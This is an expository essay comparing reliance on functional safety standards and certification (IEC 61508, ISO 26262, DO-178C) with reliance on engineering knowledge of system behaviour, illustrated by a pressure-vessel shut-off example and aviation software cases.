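# Standards compliance or engineering knowledge of behaviour as the basis for judging a system safe

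## How functional safety standards turn risk into required work

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing the right thing at the right time. It covers a shut-off that closes a valve before a vessel bursts, an airbag controller, and the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. A thicker vessel wall doesn't count, because a wall never has to act. Companies that build such systems usually have to show an authority or a customer that they followed a recognised standard. Some engineers consider this the best available reason to trust a system, while others object that a company can follow a standard fully and still not know how its system behaves. Both groups use terms that come largely from the international standard IEC 61508.

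Until the 1980s, protection logic mostly ran on electromechanical relays, whose behaviour an engineer could work out from the wiring diagram. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, recounts the early objections to programmable controllers, which were that software was harder to understand and easier to change, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and that the profession had no agreed practice for writing it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508 in 1998 to establish such a practice. The current edition dates from 2010. A third is in preparation, and IEC voting on its first part was due to close on 13 November 2026. Process plant, nuclear power, machinery, railways and cars have their own standards that follow the same pattern.

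### Hazards and two kinds of failure

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. For a pressure vessel, one hazard is pressure above the design limit. The vessel may hold, or it may rupture with nobody nearby, but the state is dangerous enough that a protection system should end it quickly. Protection systems can fail, and IEC 61508 sorts their failures into two classes.

A random hardware failure comes from wear or physical breakdown, such as a spring cracking or a circuit aging. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, glosses "random" as "your kit breaks", and the word has no deeper statistical meaning here. Nobody can tell when a particular valve will stick, but large numbers of similar valves stick at a fairly steady rate, and manufacturers and plant operators can count the cases.

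A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The trigger may be an unusual combination of inputs, a wrong sensor reading or, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, an operator's faulty data entry. Replacing the failed part with an identical new one does not fix the problem, because the new part has the same mistake. Hardware can also fail systematically. For example, a valve whose actuator is too weak for the pressure will fail to close even when new. Under the definitions that Ladkin quotes, every failure of a safety-related system that is not a random hardware failure is systematic, so all software failures are systematic.

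Suppose the program guarding the vessel treats any pressure reading above the sensor's range as a sensor fault and keeps the last good value instead. The program closes the valve whenever pressure rises slowly enough to produce a reading between the trip point and the top of the sensor's range. But if pressure jumps from below the trip point to beyond that range between two readings, the program discards the high reading and leaves the valve open every time.

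This program's failure rate is the share of overpressure events that are fast. That share depends on the plant as much as on the code. An engineer would have to know about the flaw to know which share to look up, and would then repair the flaw. Most mistakes left in a finished program are ones nobody has found, so engineers cannot work out their frequency by reading the design. According to a note in the standard, hardware failure rates can be predicted "with reasonable accuracy", but systematic failures cannot, because the events leading to them are hard to foresee. Engineers can still try to estimate a rate by running the program against many realistic demands.

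According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from the certification company exida, the standards committees chose to count random failures in the probability analysis and leave out systematic ones. They reasoned that a change of design or procedure could permanently remove a systematic failure, which is true once someone has found the fault.

### From a hazard to an integrity level

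IEC 61508 sets out a life cycle of 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning. The vessel example shows how the main phases connect.

Work begins with hazard analysis. In process plants the usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which designers, operators and maintenance staff go through the plant drawings section by section. They combine a physical quantity (flow, pressure, temperature) with a guide word (no, more, less, reverse) and ask what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For "more pressure" at a vessel, they might find that an outlet valve could close when it should not, and that the vessel could then rupture. They then estimate how often the overpressure would occur, for example 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Lundteigen notes that such estimates often come from company tables based on expert judgement and operating experience.

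A regulator or the company then has to set the risk target, which is how often a rupture is tolerable. The target cannot be zero, so setting one means accepting some rare harm. The offshore oil industry often uses a target of one loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, in 10,000 years. In the vessel example, the tolerable rupture rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 5,000 years.

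If every overpressure that the shut-off misses ends in a rupture, and nothing else protects the vessel, the rupture rate equals the overpressure rate multiplied by the shut-off's probability of failure on demand (PFD). The largest PFD that the plant can accept is then:

2 × 10⁻⁴ per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 2 × 10⁻³

The software-controlled shut-off may fail on at most 2 in 1,000 demands. Put the other way round, it has to cut the risk by a factor of 500. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), grades that state how reliable a safety function must be. For functions that act on demand, meaning less than once a year on average, the levels are these:

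| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The vessel's shut-off is a SIL 2 function. SIL 2 covers a range of failure probabilities, so a shut-off that failed on 9 demands in 1,000 would still qualify, but the vessel would rupture more than four times as often as the plant can tolerate. Designers therefore have to carry the target of 2 in 1,000 forward along with the level. For functions that act more often or all the time, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ at the upper limit of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the lower limit of SIL 4.

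The required level also depends on the assumptions behind it, even when the software stays the same. If engineers add an independent mechanical relief valve that fails once in ten demands, the shut-off is allowed to fail on 2 in 100 demands, which is SIL 1. If they instead leave out the valve and raise the estimated overpressure rate to once a year, the target drops to 2 failures in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

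The results go into a safety requirements specification. It records more than two dozen items for each safety function, including what the function measures, the value at which it trips, the safe state it must reach, how quickly it must do so and its SIL. For the vessel, an entry might require the valve to close within a set time once pressure passes the trip point. A second specification turns this into requirements for the program, including what to do with an invalid reading. The mistake about out-of-range values could enter at this stage, or a reviewer could catch it.

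### A calculation for hardware, a table for software

For hardware, the target leads to a calculation. The shut-off consists of a pressure transmitter, a controller and a valve, and it fails if any of them fails. The failures that count are dangerous ones that stay hidden until a test or a real emergency. Let a component suffer these at a rate of λ per hour, and let technicians test it every τ hours. A failure falls on average halfway through the interval, so the component then stands useless for half an interval, and the chance that an emergency finds it dead is about λτ/2. With illustrative rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the transmitter, 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller's electronics and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the valve, and one test a year (8,760 hours), the sum is:

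PFD ≈ (4.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00197

That is just within the limit of 0.002. Testing every second year would double the figure, putting it over the limit but still within the SIL 2 band. The engineer could then buy a better valve, fit a second one or go back to yearly tests.

Manufacturers' failure rates can be optimistic, so the standard also requires a minimum level of redundancy. Lundteigen compares this requirement to brake pads because it limits how far anyone relies on the calculation. The minimum depends on how well engineers understand the device and on what share of its failures either leave the plant safe or are detected by self-checks. In one of her examples, a transmitter of the less predictable type, with 85% of its failures in those two categories, needs a second transmitter at SIL 2. A manufacturer with extensive field data can take another route that drops this requirement.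 After start-up, the plant's staff record actual failures, recalculate the PFD and change the test interval if the design figure was wrong.

For the program inside the controller, the target of 2 in 1,000 is used only to select the SIL 2 column in a set of tables. Each row names a prescribed measure, which is a technique or activity such as a coding rule or a test coverage target, and each cell grades how strongly the standard requires or recommends that measure at a given integrity level. A few measures are mandatory. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" measure must record the reason. *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a help page from the supplier Omron, explains this rule for the hardware tables. A developer can replace a "recommended" measure with another of similar power without giving a reason.

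At SIL 2, Lundteigen's version of the table on languages and tools would highly recommend that the vessel's programmers use a strongly typed language, in which the compiler rejects mismatched kinds of data, and certified compilers and tools. Automated checking of the error-prone parts of the language has no grade at SIL 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3.

The methods for writing requirements also become stricter as the SIL rises. According to the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry guide to what assessors should check, structured ordinary language may be enough at SIL 1 and 2. Semi-formal notations, such as state diagrams with an exact meaning, are introduced at SIL 3, and formal methods, in which engineers write the specification as mathematics, at SIL 4. The guide also repeats the standard's informal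 scale of rigour. The lowest grade, the minimum at SIL 1 and 2, covers work with limited objective criteria for success, such as tests that rely on the tester's judgement. The middle grade, for SIL 3 where available, calls for objective criteria, and the top grade calls for systematic reasoning such as a proof.

If the analysts had estimated that overpressure would occur once a year instead of once every ten years, the programmers would have to do more checking, write more exact requirements and meet stricter acceptance criteria, even though they might end up with the same code.

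The tables give no way to convert this work back into a probability. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the standards apply their probability targets only to random hardware faults and define no metric for the effectiveness of software measures. Sojka (2024), in *Introduction to safety engineering*, a lecture course at the Czech Technical University, explains that the approach is indirect because a continuously running function at the highest level is allowed to fail dangerously only about once in 10,000 years, and no developer has time to test for that. The step from "the team did the SIL 2 work" to "the program will fail on fewer than 2 in 1,000 demands" is therefore a judgement by the experienced engineers who wrote the tables. It may be a good judgement, but it does not use the vessel's own figures.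 This part of the scheme seems likely to last, since the annex on selecting techniques is still binding in the draft of the next software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025).

The procedure ends with an independent assessment. How independent the assessor must be from the developers depends on the SIL. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough, and at SIL 4 the standard highly recommends an independent organisation. At the levels in between, novel or complex projects call for more independence. For example, an independent person can assess a familiar kind of SIL 2 project, but a separate department should assess an unfamiliar one.

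Many of the assessor's checks concern the records. The 61508 Association asks for evidence that the software requirements have a revision number, were written by the authors named in the project plan, and were reviewed and approved. The assessor also reads a sample of the requirements to check that they are precise and unambiguous. The Association's guide recommends focusing the sample on timing, interfaces and complex logic, where problems are common, and lists repeated rewording of one requirement as a warning sign. The validation plan must contain test cases for every software safety requirement and every mode of operation, including reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. The assessment can therefore cover the content of the design, but time limits its depth. According to Lundteigen, assessing a process plant typically takes one or two people a few days of preparation and a visit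 of one or two days, with spot checks of the main documents.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts the scheme to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers derive them from how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the driver could still keep control. The standard keeps the division between the two classes of failure. Developers manage systematic failures through rigorous development processes and hold random hardware failures to numerical limits, as Rajaram (2020) explains for the chip maker Texas Instruments. The vessel's shut-off has a single simple duty, but ISO 26262 extends the scheme to functions such as steering, which exist for driving and, as Adler and Klaes observe, tend to be more complex than a dedicated safety function.

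DO-178C, published in 2011, covers software in aircraft. Its levels run from A, where a software failure could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The standard sets objectives, 71 at level A and 26 at level D, rather than listing techniques to choose from, so developers have some freedom in how they meet them. They must show, for instance, that the code traces back to requirements and that tests have exercised its structure, which at level A is judged by a strict measure called MC/DC. DO-178C is more explicit about probability than its industrial counterpart, warning that meeting a software level does not assign a failure rate to the software.

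### Certificates, safety cases and evidence

Compliance means meeting a standard's requirements and having records of the work to show it. Certification adds a formal statement from an authority or independent body that a product or process meets stated requirements. In industrial control, companies such as exida and the German TÜV organisations certify transmitters, controllers and development tools, and plant builders assemble safety functions largely from certified parts. In aviation, the authority approves software as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment, not as a separate product.

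A certificate is a statement about requirements, and regulators can treat it as no more than that. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took part in the meetings behind the 61508 Association's guide, but according to a footnote in the guide, HSE inspectors need not accept such an assessment as "appropriate and sufficient evidence that software is safe".

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its author starts with a claim, such as "the vessel will not rupture more than once in 5,000 years", breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and states the assumptions. A standard can require a safety case, as ISO 26262 does. But according to Adler and Klaes, an auditor can check every document that a standard demands while the argument that those documents add up to safety stays implicit. The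 premises of that argument, such as that safety functions are fairly simple, may no longer hold for the system under audit. A safety case requires the builder to write the argument out, so reviewers can look for flaws in it.

The evidence can be about the process, meaning how people developed the system, or about the product, meaning what the finished system does. Process evidence includes review minutes, the programmers' training records and the compiler's certificate. Product evidence comes from analysis, testing or use, such as a proof that the program closes the vessel's valve for every reading above the trip point, or a record of the valve closing in time during a simulated pressure rise. IEC 61508 calls for both kinds. For software, though, the integrity level mostly governs which methods developers use and how rigorously they apply them. The assessor infers the low failure rate from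 those methods, although nobody has measured it.

Suppose the vessel's shut-off is finished. The hardware calculation gives 0.00197, the programmers have followed the SIL 2 column, and an independent assessor has signed the report, but the program still discards readings above the sensor's range. A reviewer following the standard might have caught this, or it might have taken someone who had studied how fast this vessel can fill. The dispute is over whether a particular system should be judged safe enough because its builders did the work a recognised standard prescribes, or because they can explain, in a form others can check, what it will do and why.

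## The case for relying on standards and certification

Engineers who defend standards argue from the fact that nobody can inspect a finished program and count the mistakes left in it. The programmers of the vessel's shut-off believed it was sound, as nearly every team does on delivery, so a customer or regulator needs better grounds than the builders' confidence. The defenders think the best available grounds are a record of disciplined work done to rules that other people wrote, though they rarely claim that a certificate proves a system safe.

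### Lessons from other people's failures

A standards committee can draw on the failures of a whole industry, while a single company may design a flight computer or a pressure shut-off only once in ten years, and its engineers may never see one fail badly. John Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, argues that this accumulated experience gives standards a solid "floor", making systems built to them very likely to be adequately safe. The committees behind DO-178 included all the interested parties, met in public as the law requires, and have revised the document three times since 1982.

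Some of that experience is recorded in rules whose purpose is easy to miss. At level A, tests must achieve MC/DC, which means showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. The obvious aim is thorough testing, but Rushby identifies two more. Because engineers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code, and any code that no requirement accounts for shows up as untested.

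A coverage target could have exposed the flaw in the vessel's shut-off. If the requirements omitted readings above the sensor's range, no test would have included one. The coverage report would then have listed the branch that keeps the last good value as never run, and somebody would have had to explain what it was for. A team designing its own test plan might drop the coverage target as a duplicate of other testing and lose this check without noticing. However, if the requirements specified keeping the last good value, the test would pass and the flaw would remain.

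Standards often give such rules without the reasons for them. The committee behind DO-178C published brief explanations of some objectives, and Holloway began reconstructing the standard's unstated overall argument for NASA in *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

A company that argues for its system's safety from scratch has less collective experience to draw on. Rushby cites the RAF Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, whose safety case an independent review found worthless. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same accident to warn of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this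 a bold statement. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because offshore drilling and flying have different dangers whichever method the regulator uses.

### Rules set before the results

Suppose the coverage report for the shut-off arrives two weeks before the plant is due to start and shows four pieces of untested code. A team that sets its own acceptance criteria at that point can find a reason why each piece doesn't matter, and some of the reasons may be good. If the plan set the coverage target a year earlier, the team has to write the tests, remove the code or record a justification that an assessor will read.

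At the start of an aviation project, the authority and the manufacturer formally settle which regulations and special conditions apply. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. It may offer an alternative to a DO-178 objective, but it must show that the alternative meets the objective's intent.

Car developers face pressure to accept less rigorous safety work. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn them against accepting poor initial quality on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. They also warn against using the immaturity of machine-learning practice as an excuse for neglecting well-known practice in the rest of the software. They look to a company's safety culture to resist both. An outside rule has the advantage of also binding companies whose safety culture is weak.

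However, this protection begins only once someone has assigned an integrity level. A team under pressure can weaken the requirement beforehand by giving the vessel's relief valve too much credit for reducing risk. The shut-off would then need to meet only SIL 1 instead of SIL 2, and the team could comply fully with the less demanding requirements.

### Work that an outsider can check

A regulator cannot easily test a developer's claim to understand a system, but it can check whether a review took place, who attended and what happened to the problems they found. This gives the regulator leverage. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, report on a 2014 workshop about whether software safety standards work. One view they describe is that even a mediocre standard could improve safety, because the assessor can withhold approval until the developer adopts a safer design or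 better tools.

In American civil aviation, the checking follows a set sequence. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) list four reviews, known in the industry as stages of involvement:

- **Planning.** The reviewer reads the plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance, and asks whether carrying them out would meet every objective that applies.
- **Development.** The reviewer picks sample requirements and follows each one through the design into the code, then works back from code to requirements. Code without a requirement becomes a finding, as does a requirement without code.
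- **Verification.** The reviewer examines test cases, results and coverage in the same way.
- **Final certification.** This review typically follows an inspection by the company's own quality staff. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022), a guide from a supplier of testing tools, it focuses on whether the compliance evidence is complete and correct.

At every stage the reviewer also examines version control and looks for evidence that the quality staff were active during the work. The software level and the company's history both affect how closely the FAA involves itself. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, one condition for reusing an older development process is that it has no known deficiencies, and the FAA may ask for proof that the company has closed earlier audit findings.

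The reviewer still needs judgement. According to the foreword to the 2011 guidelines, staff should use it to supplement the instructions, because no document can cover every situation. The FAA's *Order 8110.49A* has since replaced those guidelines. It cut most of the chapters but kept the one on reviews.

The reviewer sometimes works for the manufacturer. The FAA charges no fee for certification and lacks the staff to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to "designated engineering representatives", whom it approves but the manufacturers employ. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, and reports the defence that an employee knows the system better than an outsider could. The National Academies, which advise the US government, likewise found that operators and manufacturers know their aircraft much better than the FAA does. That defence concedes part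 of the original argument, because if good checking depends on inside knowledge, the public must still trust the developer's employees, although a written standard limits what they can approve.

### A fixed product to analyse

Anyone who prefers direct analysis of a system to compliance records still needs to know which system they are analysing. Suppose an engineer proves that the shut-off closes the valve for every reading above the trip point. The proof covers one version of the source code with one set of constants. If a technician then loads a build from the following week, nobody knows whether the proof applies to the program installed on the vessel. An engineer also can't prove that the program meets its requirements unless somebody has written them down and kept them up to date.

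Standards require developers to number requirements, link each one to its code and tests, and record every version on all projects, including those where nobody would otherwise have done so. The FAA adds conformity inspections, both of the software as a part and of its installation in the aircraft.

Critics can hardly reject this argument, but it proves less than it seems to. Graydon and Holloway give version control as an example of a necessary condition for safety work, then point out that a standard could cover every known condition of this kind and still fail, because its measures might be too weak or an important condition might be undiscovered. Developers can also trace a mistaken requirement perfectly from the specification through the code to a passing test.

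### The record of civil aviation

Defenders of standards find their best evidence in aviation. Rushby reported in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, said something similar about aircraft losses, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service, and found the result both comforting and surprising. Both wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part. Software has also prevented accidents. Terrain-warning systems have largely ended crashes in which a disoriented crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

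It is not obvious how DO-178 could produce such a record. Its objectives concern whether the code does what the requirements say, while the regulator's target for catastrophic failures is a rate of fewer than one per billion flight hours. Level A adds only two objectives and more independent checking to level B, yet its target failure rate is 100 times lower.

Rushby's proposed link is the idea of possibly perfect software, meaning software that will never have a safety failure however long it runs. Assurance work can't show that a program is perfect, but it can make perfection more likely. One way to read that probability is to imagine all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same job with the same care, and to ask what share of them would be free of dangerous faults. Only imperfect software can fail, so:

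P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect assumes that any imperfect program will fail, so the development process has to bring the chance of imperfection down to one in a billion. Rushby doubts that it does. From the incidents on record, he estimated that recent aircraft software was failing about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although they get no credit for it under DO-178, and this testing might plausibly keep the chance that an imperfect program fails below 10⁻³. On those figures, the chance of imperfection after level A work is about 10⁻⁴, so one program in 10,000 would contain a dangerous fault. That is a good result, but it is 100,000 times worse than one in a billion.

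Rushby shows in a later set of slides, *Explaining Software Certification*, that a weaker figure could still be valuable. The Airbus A320 family had flown about 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure. That record alone supports only about even odds of another 10⁸ hours without one. But if level A work gives a 99% chance that the software is perfect, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of avoiding such a failure for its whole life, however long that is, because perfect software never fails. Confidence based only on testing shrinks as the number of future flights it must cover grows. This is probably the strongest theoretical defence of process evidence, because it identifies something process evidence can supply and testing cannot.

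The argument must also cover the other 1%. Rushby answers that a new type starts with a small fleet, perhaps ten aircraft in the first six months, and that each period without a failure justifies the next. The slides suggest that tests showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 would be enough to begin with. That is too weak, because ten aircraft make roughly 10,000 flights in six months, and software that failed once in 1,000 flights would almost certainly fail during them. Testing would have to show no more than about one failure in a million flights to raise the chance of a safe start from 99% to 99.99%. The 99% is also an assumption, and Rushby lists estimating the real figure for each software level as future work.

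### How much of the record belongs to the standard

DO-178 arrived in an industry that already had other protections. According to Rushby, few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and take the standard seriously instead of doing only what it literally requires. Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers, which makes it harder to miss a problem between two systems. Investigators publish the causes of accidents and incidents, and their findings shape later designs and standards. Pilots are another protection. Daniels recalls a Boeing 777 that pitched out of control near Perth in 2005 after its motion-sensing unit failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally, so the event was not counted in the crash statistics.

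Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, credits aviation's good record mostly to conservative design and learning from service. Downer argues that tests and models cannot establish failure rates this low, so in practice regulators predict a new airliner's reliability from the record of its predecessors, which works because the designs change so little. Military aircraft used composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical linkages with electronic signals, for decades before airliner manufacturers adopted them. Concorde broke with the established design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which by Downer's reckoning made it about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, however. Concorde also entered service in 1976, six years before the first DO-178, so its record can't show what the standard adds. But Downer's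 explanation would account for much of aviation's good record even if DO-178 contributed little.

Graydon and Holloway find the argument from history unconvincing because careful developers may both comply with standards and build safe systems, in which case their care would explain the safety. Several participants in their workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without standards. On that view, standards matter mainly for other teams, by teaching good practice or keeping incompetent firms out.

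The kinds of failure on record are more informative than the number of crashes. Rushby found that essentially all flight software failures came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels saw the same pattern in most of the incidents in a public list, including the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw, where the software did exactly what its requirements specified. An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows how flawed requirements can cause a failure. Two computers managed the aircraft's fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the shared data line. When both reported faults, the system selected the one that could no longer send data. The backups stayed off because the two main computers had not both signalled that they had failed. Engines lost power for lack of fuel, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam.

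DO-178 concentrates on making code match its requirements, and aircraft software seems to fail least in this respect. That is reasonable evidence that the standard achieves this narrower purpose, but it isn't conclusive, because companies keep their internal data private and outsiders learn only of faults that cause an incident. Daniels knew of no public figures for the defect rate at level A or for the value of any single objective. The one comparison he cites, from a disputed study of the C-130J transport aircraft, found no significant difference between levels A and B.

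Rushby concludes that DO-178B seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why. Daniels takes this as a reason to leave the standard alone. Companies looking for savings want to drop some objectives, and without knowing which ones matter, they could drop one that has been preventing accidents. He proposes an experiment in which one team would check existing open-source software to level D, while another would take it to level C and then up through B to A. The experiment would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent.

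### What compliance asks for, and what its defenders concede

ISO 26262 itself requires more than a completed checklist. *State of the art for "safe Linux"* (Sherwood, 2024) quotes the standard's rule for judging whether a developer has achieved an objective, which takes into account the standard's own requirements, the state of the art in technical solutions and the "applicable engineering domain knowledge" at the time. If other brake suppliers know that a certain sensor gives false readings in heavy rain, a team that completes every item for its ASIL but ignores the problem has not complied in good faith. The clause brings the two sides of the dispute closer together, but it also makes the assessor's job harder, because checking a team's knowledge of brakes requires expertise in brakes.

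Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, treats conformance as necessary for trust but insufficient. He and Wagner base the decision to release a self-driving car on as much testing as is practicable, engineering rigour, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture. Following established standards is part of the rigour. They write that best practices are "not a panacea", but that a developer should still establish that it followed them. Testing alone leaves too much doubt about rare events, and it is hard to argue that questionable engineering will produce a safe car. A developer's failure to follow good practice therefore counts heavily against its product, though following it counts only moderately in the product's favour.

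Koopman has also warned against arguing safety from a standard that doesn't address the risk. The standard has to suit the system's domain, scope and integrity level. Every passenger car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, but these mainly cover mechanical and electrical matters and address electronics only at a high level. A manufacturer can comply with all of them without showing anything about its software. Koopman is wary of carmakers' private software guidelines too, because the public cannot examine them and some fall short of accepted practice.

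Elektrobit, which sells certified automotive software, also acknowledges in its blog post *Safety-certified Linux?* that certification covers only a defined scope and does not guarantee safety in every context. It adds that assessors lose objectivity when they help to write the compliance package. Elektrobit has a commercial reason to make these points, since the post recommends its own product over rivals with narrower certificates, but a buyer would still be wise to ask about scope.

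Rushby concedes the most, accepting that a general standard may demand too much work on one part of a system and too little on another, and that the authority may certify the system without noticing. The conditions that helped DO-178 succeed were also changing when he wrote. Manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without a tradition of safety culture, watching their subcontractors less closely, and relying on designated representatives who were outside consultants with less inside knowledge of the system. He recommended that certification depend less on how developers worked and more on examining the requirements, specifications and code they produced.

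## The case for relying on knowledge of how the system behaves

Rushby's advice to look harder at requirements and code comes from someone who broadly trusts certification. Other engineers trust it less. They think an assessor should first expect an account, open to checking, of what the system does in normal, degraded and unexpected conditions, and why. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A prescribed measure is worded without reference to any particular system.
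2. Carrying out the measure yields a record that somebody carried it out.
3. Choosing what to analyse and test requires knowledge of the system's modes, interactions, timing and limits.
4. That knowledge comes from studying the system.
5. Compliance can therefore be complete while the knowledge is missing.

Hardly anyone disputes that the measures are general, since a table written for both pressure vessels and railway signals can't go into detail about either. The work also produces records, although these may contain more than a signature. A test report, for instance, includes results that a reader can learn from.

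The need for knowledge also has good support. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Space Shuttle's main engine, which its designers put together with little earlier study of the materials and parts. When turbine blades cracked, engineers had to ask whether the cause was flawed material, heat or vibration, and how long an engine could run on a cracked blade. "Without detailed understanding, confidence can not be attained," Feynman wrote. Fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, is a partial exception. It often finds faults that other checks missed, and the person running it needs little knowledge of the program to notice a crash. But if a shut-off leaves a valve open without crashing, someone has to know that the valve should have closed to recognise the fault.

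The fourth step is the most contestable, because it treats studying the system and carrying out the measures as separate activities. A HAZOP team is studying the vessel when it goes through the drawings and asks what "more pressure" would do. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare's view that tests are valuable mainly because they expose weaknesses in the developers' methods, concentration and skills. The Council also suggests that much of the benefit of DO-178B may come from the safety culture it induces. If so, a team that carries out the measures well may acquire much of the knowledge in the process.

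How much a team learns about its system from certification seems to depend on who does the work and when. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying software security. According to the National Research Council, vendors typically hire a contractor to write the required documents, and a second contractor team reads them, so a product can pass without the evaluators understanding in depth how it works. The evaluation of Microsoft's Windows 2000 cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after release, too late to teach its designers much. Even before its own evaluation, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities that Windows 2000 had.

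This example only partly supports the critics. Microsoft had studied how attackers might reach the newer system, but it had also run automated code-checking tools, which are as general as any measure in a standard. The comparison concerns security rather than safety, and a member of the committee had taken part in the work at Microsoft. The argument shows that a team can comply with a standard without understanding its system, but not how often this happens.

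### What a tester of the shut-off has to know

A compliant file for the vessel's shut-off might contain the HAZOP minutes, the SIL 2 calculation, a numbered requirements specification, the certificate for the compiler, a coding-standard report, signed code reviews, a test for every requirement, full coverage results, the hardware figure of 0.00197 and the independent assessor's report. Every item can be accurate and the shut-off can still fail if the specification requires the program to keep the last good value whenever a reading is out of range.

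Some invented figures show what it would take to find the flaw. Let the trip point be 10 bar, the top of the sensor's range 11 bar and the vessel's design limit 16 bar. The sensor's output lags half a second behind the true pressure, the controller takes a reading every half second, and the valve needs one second to close. In the worst case, a correct program has the valve shut two seconds after the pressure passes 10 bar. If the pressure rises steadily at *r* bar per second until then, it peaks at:

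10 + 2*r* bar

A correct shut-off therefore protects the vessel as long as pressure rises no faster than 3 bar per second. But the flawed program acts only on readings between 10 and 11 bar, and successive readings are *r*/2 bar apart. Up to 2 bar per second, at least one reading always falls in that band and the valve closes. At higher speeds the readings can skip the band, depending on when they happen to fall:

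P(valve stays open) = 1 − 2/*r*

At 2.5 bar per second, the shut-off fails one time in five. A tester who raises the pressure slowly will never see it fail, and one who happens to choose 2.5 bar per second but runs the test only once has an 80% chance of recording a pass. To design a test that reveals the failure, the tester has to know how fast this vessel can fill, how often the controller takes a reading and where the sensor's range ends.

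If the controller loses power and restarts when the pressure is already 12 bar, it has no last good value, and a program that starts from zero will leave the valve open. A tester would also want to know whether a restart erases the record of a faulty sensor, as it did on the Boeing 777 that pitched out of control near Perth. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly explain in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that one of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier and the software had correctly ignored it. After a restart, the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty, so when a backup failed too, the software went back to using the broken one.

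A stuck sensor is harder to notice, because a transmitter frozen at 8 bar still sends a valid number. Someone who knows that the pressure in this vessel normally varies by a few tenths of a bar could set the controller to treat an unchanging signal as a fault, and then test that it does.

A defender of IEC 61508 can fairly reply that the specification and tests it requires already include entries for response times, invalid readings and foreseeable abnormal conditions, so a reviewer will notice if one is blank. But a reviewer can also accept "closes within two seconds" without knowing that two seconds is enough only when the pressure changes by less than 3 bar per second.

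### The inductive gap

In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely but not certain. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, use "inductive gap" for the distance between a good development process and the low failure rate that a safety function needs. They think the gap is large because the two involve different kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes chance events in the world, while confidence in a process reflects what people know. Standards accept confidence in the process as evidence of a low failure rate without justifying that inference.

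In the York group's view, a good process makes test results and proofs more trustworthy, but a trustworthy result can still be irrelevant to the hazard. They want developers to write an argument connecting the evidence to the safety function. Their example is a long-range air-to-air missile whose software must not cause a premature launch. The design has two interlock components, written differently so that one mistake is less likely to defeat both. For each component, the developers provide black-box tests and a mathematical analysis of its states, and they state their assumption that they have identified every hazardous failure.

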